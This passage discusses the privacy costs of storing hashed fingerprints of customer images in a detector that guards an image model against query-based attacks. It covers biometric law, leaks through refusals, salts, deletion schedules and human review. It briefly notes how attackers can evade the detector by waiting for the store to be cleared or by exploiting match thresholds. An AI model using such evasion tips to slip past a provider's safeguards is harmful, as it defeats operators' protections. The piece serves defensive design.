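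Privacy law may still apply after a provider deletes the original images. Amazon's face collections, for example, store vectors (lists of numbers that represent faces) rather than the face images. AWS still warns customers in its FAQs that laws on biometric data may require consent and deletion, and explains how to delete the vectors. A detector's summaries of whole images differ from face vectors, but a provider shouldn't assume they are exempt from privacy law just because they are numbers.

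Hashing also doesn't stop the detector's answers from revealing information about other customers' queries. If a provider compares queries from all accounts and refuses near-duplicates, a customer who is refused when uploading a picture for the first time can infer that somebody else recently sent almost the same one. The salt doesn't prevent this, because the provider computes the hashes itself. A provider can reduce the leak by acting only after a series of matches with other accounts, but an attacker then gets more answers.

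If a provider stores fingerprints without account names, someone who steals them learns less. But the provider then can't find a customer's fingerprints when that customer asks to have them deleted, or tell whether 20 matches came from one account or several.

Deleting fingerprints early protects privacy but weakens detection. Blacklight clears its store every day or two, which limits how many fingerprints a thief can take but lets an attacker wait for the store to be cleared and then continue. If the provider also replaces the salt and destroys the old one, a forgotten backup of the fingerprints becomes useless to anyone who hasn't already copied the old salt.

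Staff reviewing an alarm can't judge from 50 hashes whether a customer sent an attack or a video, so they need to see the images. The provider could keep only the flagged images, for a few days, with strict limits on who can see them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would store about one in every thousand ordinary images. The share could be far higher for customers with fixed cameras, whose images often show people who don't know the service exists.
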